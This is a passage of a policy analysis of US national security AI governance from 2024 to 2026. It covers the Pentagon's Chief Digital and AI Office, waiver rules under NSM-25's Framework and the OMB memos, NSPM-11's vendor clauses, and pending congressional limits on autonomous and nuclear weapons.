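Suppose that war breaks out and a commander urgently wants software that identifies vehicles in drone footage, but the independent evaluation would take another two months. The CDAO could find that waiting would be an unacceptable impediment to a critical operation and waive only the evaluation. The programme would still have to train the operators and test the software in realistic conditions. The national security adviser would learn the details within three days, but the public would eventually see only the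 department's total number of waivers.

Three days is quick for this kind of report, but the report came after the decision, and the adviser did not have to approve the waiver. The Framework also set no limit on renewals, so a programme could in principle skip the same practice for years if the CDAO kept finding good reasons to renew.

M-24-10 worked differently inside the Pentagon, where each military service's own Chief AI Officer decided on waivers for that service's systems. The Army's officer, for example, would rule on an Army personnel tool. The Framework was less clear about who could decide. It gave the power to "Chief AI Officers", and NSM-25 implied that the NSA and the two other defence intelligence agencies each had one. A footnote allowed the secretary of defense to combine the components' waiver reports into one, which suggests that the White House expected more than one official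 in the department to grant waivers. The Framework did not say whether these officials included the services' Chief AI Officers. The department could have settled this in the guidance it had to issue by April 2025.

### What the department had done by late 2024

The CDAO's office began work within five days of the signing. On 29 October 2024, Turner and the department's policy office held a first meeting with representatives from across the department. Turner said in DefenseScoop's *How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House's new rules* (2024) that they had counted 66 actions to coordinate from NSM-25, the Framework and the classified annex. Turner also said that NSM-25 had already brought AI more attention from leaders and more resources.

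Matthew Johnson, who led the office's work on responsible AI, was helping run a government-wide group on the minimum practices. His team had built a toolkit that takes developers through the department's ethics principles and matches them with technical resources, such as ways to check a dataset for bias. Developers can then show the results to the official who must approve the system. The toolkit was voluntary within the department, but the group was adapting it to help other agencies meet the requirements of M-24-10 and NSM-25.

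Turner confirmed that the department would revisit Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in light of the new rules. Turner later said the directive's approval process was "well positioned" to take in the minimum practices, which suggests the department would add to its existing reviews rather than rewrite them.

After NSM-25, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office released an undated progress report, *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use*. It said the CDAO would not issue waivers for the time being and the department had none to report. The office had built an "initial list" of AI uses and was still writing guidance on how components should apply the minimum practices and certify that they had done so. It planned to finish checking its approach to M-24-10 by 10 January.

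The lack of waivers is weak evidence of compliance. M-24-10's practices took effect on 1 December 2024, so the department had to apply them to any system that needed them, get a waiver or stop using the system. But the department had only an initial list, so it could easily have had systems that nobody had yet identified as risky. The statement also gave little information about national security systems, because the Framework's practices had not yet started.

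### M-25-21

The budget office replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025 but kept the position of Chief AI Officer. Its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025), gave each agency 60 days to retain its officer or name a new one. The CDAO's role as Chief AI Officer therefore no longer depended on Executive Order 14110, at least for ordinary systems.

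M-25-21 favors AI adoption more than M-24-10 did. It directs agencies to let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of an AI system, and it exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. But the officer still controls waivers. The intelligence agencies, including those inside the Department of Defense, do not have to follow the memo's risk practices.

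It also borrowed the term "high-impact AI" for ordinary systems, so between April 2025 and June 2026 the CDAO worked with two sets of rules for high-impact AI. Their waiver procedures differed in several ways:

| | The Framework | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AI in national security systems | Other AI |
| Grounds | Greater risk to privacy, civil liberties or safety; unacceptable impediment to critical operations; exceptionally grave damage to national security | Greater overall risk to safety or rights; unacceptable impediment to critical operations |
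| Duration | One year, renewable | No fixed limit, but the officer must certify it every year |
| Delegation | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Report | To the department head and the national security adviser within three days | To the budget office within 30 days |
| Published | Yearly totals | A summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, where law and policy allow |

Under M-25-21, information reaches the White House more slowly, but far more is made public. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. In a footnote, Vought referred agencies to existing policies on those systems, such as Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. The footnote did not mention NSM-25 or the Framework, although both were still in force.

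M-25-21 required each agency to publish a compliance plan by 30 September 2025 and then every two years until 2036. The Department of Defense is exempt from the inventory but not from this requirement. It is unclear whether the department has published a plan.

### The move under research and engineering

On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the authority of the under secretary for research and engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CDAO had until then reported directly to the deputy secretary, although its charter specifies the secretary of defense.

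Feinberg argued in his memo that the change would bring AI strategy, development and use under one official, connect research more closely to operations, and make clear who would look after the department's main AI platforms in the long run. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said in *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025) that the move would help the department become an "AI-first enterprise" that quickly adopts commercial technology.

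Critics thought the CDAO would lose influence. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that moving an office away from the secretary or deputy secretary signals to the force that it "isn't a priority", whatever the intention. The Congressional Research Service called the change "an effective demotion" and pointed to the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military and once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly said this arrangement had limited the unit's influence, and Congress later ordered its director to report directly to the secretary.

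The precedent is relevant, but the two offices do different jobs. The innovation unit mostly needs access and money, while the CDAO also has to tell powerful organisations when their AI does not meet the rules. That is harder to do from one level down, especially if the under secretary's own researchers built the system. However, the move did not change the Framework's requirement to report waivers to the secretary and the national security adviser, and M-25-21 still expected the Chief AI Officer to be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary.

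Feinberg's memo also left the charter out of date, because under the 2024 text the CDAO reports directly to the secretary. It is unclear whether the department has amended the charter.

### The office in 2026

Cameron Stanley became CDAO in early 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced Stanley and a new team, and presented plans to put AI data centres on military land and attract private money for them, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

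Stanley was still in the post on 11 September 2026, when *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the department was now using its Maven Smart System for logistics, readiness and budgeting. Maven is best known for helping commanders find and strike targets. Its wider use shows why it matters that one official oversees both sets of rules, because an AI feature can begin in a command system and later be used for accounting.

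In November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO's office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new web address, SI.mil, Newsroom America reported. Trump had ordered the change, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Other parts of the government have begun to use similar titles. *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, from GovCIO Media & Research, lists "super intelligence officers" alongside Chief AI Officers. Stanley still appears to be in charge, but it is unclear whether the officer's title also changed. Vincent reported that experts urged the Pentagon to give the public more information about the renamed office, as the CDAO's office used to do.

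## Repeal and replacement, January 2025 to December 2026

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which withdrew dozens of Biden's orders. NSM-25 was not on the list, and it stayed in force because it was a separate directive, even though Executive Order 14110 had called for it. Executive Order 14148 also required the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend within 45 days, by 6 March 2025, which ones to rescind. It is unclear what the adviser recommended for NSM-25, and Trump left it in place for another 15 months.

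Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January. Trump made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and told three White House officials to review everything the government had done under Executive Order 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with that aim. The order gave the budget office 60 days to revise M-24-10, which led to new rules for AI outside national security systems, M-25-21, by April 2025. It set no such deadline for NSM-25 or the Framework, and Biden's rules for national security systems remained unchanged.

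### What became of NSM-25's orders

The Framework formally began to constrain agencies on 22 April 2025, when the minimum practices took effect and the departments' own guidance was due. It is unclear whether the Department of Defense issued that guidance, or whether any department published the yearly waiver totals. Some of this material may exist in classified form, since section 4.2 required publication only as far as feasible.

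Agencies had little reason to fear missing a deadline. Waiver notices and inventories went to the national security adviser, and Trump removed Mike Waltz from that job on 1 May 2025. Marco Rubio took it on while remaining secretary of state, and the National Security Council's staff shrank soon afterwards. After these changes, the council was unlikely to press the Pentagon for a list of high-impact AI.

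The orders on testing frontier models fared better. The AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release in December 2024. They had also tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that model came out two days before Biden signed NSM-25, so it counts towards the target of testing two models only if the target is read generously. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it as the main contact for companies that volunteer their models for testing. This part of NSM-25 needed only willing companies and a few dozen specialists, and it suited the Trump administration, which wanted close relations with the AI industry.

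### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the department on 9 January 2026. He wanted military users to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. He also set up a team to clear obstacles to AI projects and gave it the power to waive any requirement that Congress had not written into law.

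Almost every rule described so far, including the Framework, Directive 3000.09 and the department's ethics principles, is non-statutory. However, the team's power came from the secretary of defense, who cannot set aside a presidential instruction. The Framework also allowed only Chief AI Officers to waive its minimum practices, and they could not delegate that power. Until June 2026, the team could therefore lawfully waive the department's own rules, but it had no authority of its own to waive the Framework's.

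In practice the 30-day target probably mattered more. Realistic testing and independent evaluation are hard to complete in a month, and a company may release its next model before evaluators finish testing the previous one. An official who wanted to meet both the target and the Framework would have needed very fast testing or many waivers.

### What NSPM-11 ordered

Trump ended this overlap on 5 June 2026. NSPM-11, as the White House published it, applies to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems or have a national security role. It rests on four "pillars":

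- **Adoption:** agencies remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they start from commercial or open-source AI, from large and small suppliers, and build their own only where security or the mission requires it.
- **Assurance:** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company may be able to switch off, degrade or materially change a system without the government's approval.
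- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

Adoption and assurance can conflict, for example when a new model is available but needs two months of testing. NSPM-11 has no rule for which comes first. The Framework at least said that agencies should not use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its remaining risks.

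Section 3(f) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Trump did not name the Framework, but the White House had issued it to carry out section 4.2 of NSM-25, so the phrase almost certainly covers it. It is less clear whether the phrase covers guidance that departments wrote for themselves. Section 3(e) directs agencies to update their existing policies after the new guidance arrives, which suggests those policies stay in force in the meantime.

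Section 3(c) gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems, until 3 September 2026 to issue a replacement policy on governing AI in them. A revised Directive 3000.09 and a classified annex were due the same day. National security agencies therefore lost the president's minimum practices on 5 June, about three months before the replacement was due.

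Much of NSPM-11 concerns capacity. It gave agencies until 3 October to revise their purchasing processes, start exchanging data and models, create a training curriculum, and begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts. Biden had told agencies to bring foreign specialists into the country, but Trump's memorandum contains nothing on immigration. Its 15 addressees do not include the Commerce Department, which houses the institute Biden had made the centre of AI testing. Trump instead asked the secretary of defense, acting through the director of the NSA, and the director of national intelligence for standard methods of testing AI for national security.

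### The clauses on vendors

The demand for control over suppliers followed a dispute with Anthropic. The company sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

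Under Section 3(b) of NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that the terminations can be for default or for convenience. A termination for default treats the company as having broken the contract and can leave it owing money. A termination for convenience assigns no blame and usually pays the company for work already done. The clause also covers subcontractors, including firms that supply a model through a larger contractor.

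The pillars are mostly instructions to agencies, so it is hard to tell what conduct by a company would violate them. A supplier that disables its model in the middle of an operation clearly would, while one that openly negotiates a limit on surveillance before signing might not. Under the text, the agency decides whether such a limit is a violation.

### Waivers with a different purpose

Under section 3(b) of NSPM-11, an agency head can also set up a waiver process for keeping a contract that the agency would otherwise have to terminate. These waivers do not excuse agencies from applying safeguards.

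Suppose an intelligence agency relies on a company's model to sort satellite images, and the company has repeatedly refused to let the agency control updates. If the agency head finds that these refusals form a pattern of conduct, the contract has to end. The head could grant an exception while analysts move to another model, because the work is critical to the mission. The exception can last up to a year and must come with "appropriate risk mitigation measures and enhanced oversight". The head must personally report it in writing to the president's national security and science advisers within 30 days. Under the Framework, the national security adviser had to be told of a waiver within three days.

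The written justification has also changed. A Chief AI Officer had to explain why skipping a test was better than doing it, while an agency head now has to explain why the country still needs the supplier. NSPM-11 has no procedure for skipping safeguards because it doesn't list specific ones.

### NSPM-11 and the Framework compared

| | The Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine purposes, several with exceptions | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
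| Safeguards | Twelve minimum practices for high-impact AI | General standards of reliability and control, with testing |
| Inventory | Yearly list of high-impact uses | None, but the governance policy must include reporting requirements |
| Chief AI Officers | One in each covered agency, with a governance board | No mention |
| Oversight | Privacy and civil liberties officers report yearly | Commanders and agency heads are accountable |
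| Waivers | Excuse an AI system from a safeguard | Keep a contract that would otherwise end |

The new prohibitions are shorter, but weaker only in some respects. The Framework barred AI from burdening free speech only when the burden was unlawful, while NSPM-11 bans censorship without that limit. However, its ban on unlawful surveillance forbids nothing that was legal before, and it does not define "ideological bias".

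The standards for AI systems are mainly about whether a system works and whether the government controls it. NSPM-11 defines controllability, for example, as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A watchlist tool could meet all four standards and still wrongly flag one ethnic group more often than others, a problem the Framework required agencies to look for. An agency that wants to score employees' anger with the insider-threat system described earlier no longer needs a "lawful and justified reason" under presidential policy, and the Framework's requirements to give employees notice and a human review no longer apply.

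Standard testing methods could make agencies' thresholds more consistent than they were under the Framework. Trump also ordered a yearly review of Directive 3000.09.

The omission of Chief AI Officers matters less in the Pentagon than elsewhere because M-25-21 and the CDAO's charter both keep the post. But the officer lost the Framework's specific powers over national security systems, including the non-delegable decision on waivers. The governance policy could restore some of these powers, since under Section 3(c) it should "maximize consistency" with rules such as M-25-21, which provides for Chief AI Officers, minimum practices and an inventory. But M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses, so following it closely would not restore the nine bans.

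### Reactions

The administration argued that Biden had imposed "undue bureaucracy" and let agencies depend on single vendors. The White House fact sheet also pointed to "surging demand" for AI within the agencies. The administration's better argument is that an army cannot plan around software that a supplier might withdraw during a war. But dismissing uncooperative suppliers could leave the government with fewer suppliers and make it more dependent on those that remain. NSPM-11 also makes it risky for companies to ask for limits in their contracts, which are one of the few checks on military AI from outside the government.

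Critics focused on the missing detail. EPIC wrote that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy. This is harsh, since NSPM-11 does order agencies to respect all three, but it does not provide the inventory or oversight reports that might reveal a violation. Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was more worried about weapons. He warned Hegseth in a letter on 12 June that a hurried rewrite of Directive 3000.09 could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

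Other reactions were more favorable or mixed. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the updated military policies and the effort to hire technical staff, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that usually campaigns for stronger AI safeguards. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Horowitz saw more continuity than change, although the article's introduction described NSPM-11 as revoking certain Biden-era restrictions.

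Horowitz's view is easier to accept for weapons than for surveillance. Most of the rules on autonomous weapons had always come from Directive 3000.09, which NSPM-11 kept in force, subject to revision. The specific rules on watchlists, emotion detection and intelligence reports had come from the Framework, and NSPM-11 replaced them with only general principles.

### After the September deadline

It is unclear whether the governance policy or the revised Directive 3000.09 had appeared by early December 2026, three months after both were due. Part of the policy may be classified. Until it takes effect, agencies work under NSPM-11's general principles, existing law and any internal rules they wrote earlier.

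The directive attracted far more attention than the governance policy. It dates from 2012, and the department last updated it in 2023 (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). People still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than starting again.

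Meanwhile, Congress moved to put parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make the directive's existing review of autonomous weapons a statutory requirement. It would also partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive has never clearly defined. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also create a repository for reports of failures and near misses.

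The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, which mostly came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also drew on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is not hostile to these weapons. Its enforcement may be weak. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work against adversaries who adapt, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

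The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing that version with the Senate committee's draft (2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Lawmakers were still negotiating over AI chip controls in the bill on 3 December (The Washington Sun, 2026, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*). The Senate's rules on autonomous weapons therefore remained a proposal.

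### Which bans survive

The Framework took its nuclear clause almost word for word from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Rescinding the Framework did not rescind the review, but a later administration can replace a posture review at any time. Congress provided a firmer basis in December 2024 with section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section is a statement of policy with no penalty or enforcement procedure, and no statute appears to flatly forbid handing the decision to AI.

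The Senate committee's draft would supply one. It would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", and no president could withdraw that prohibition by memorandum. It is narrower than the Framework's clause, which also covers the information that reaches the president and decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association noted that the committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Under the committee's wording, an AI system could select the targets and recommend an attack, as long as a person decided to launch.

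Several of the other bans survive in part because older law covers the same ground:

- **Free speech, legal counsel and discrimination.** The Constitution still applies, and the Privacy Act restricts records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights. Executive Order 14086 of 2022, which NSPM-11 does not mention, separately barred signals intelligence collection meant to suppress dissent or disadvantage people by race or religion.
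- **Immigration.** Federal law assigns inspections at the border to immigration officers and most deportation hearings to immigration judges, which leaves little room for AI to make the final decision.
- **Casualty estimates.** The law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, so it may not reach a planning tool that only estimates the number of dead.
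- **Intelligence reports.** The intelligence agencies' analytic standards require reports to describe the quality of their sources, but the specific warning about AI has gone.

The bans on detecting emotions and on inferring religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data seem to have no direct replacement. Courts could still find a particular use unconstitutional, but someone would first have to learn about it and show that it harmed them, both of which are hard when the system is classified.
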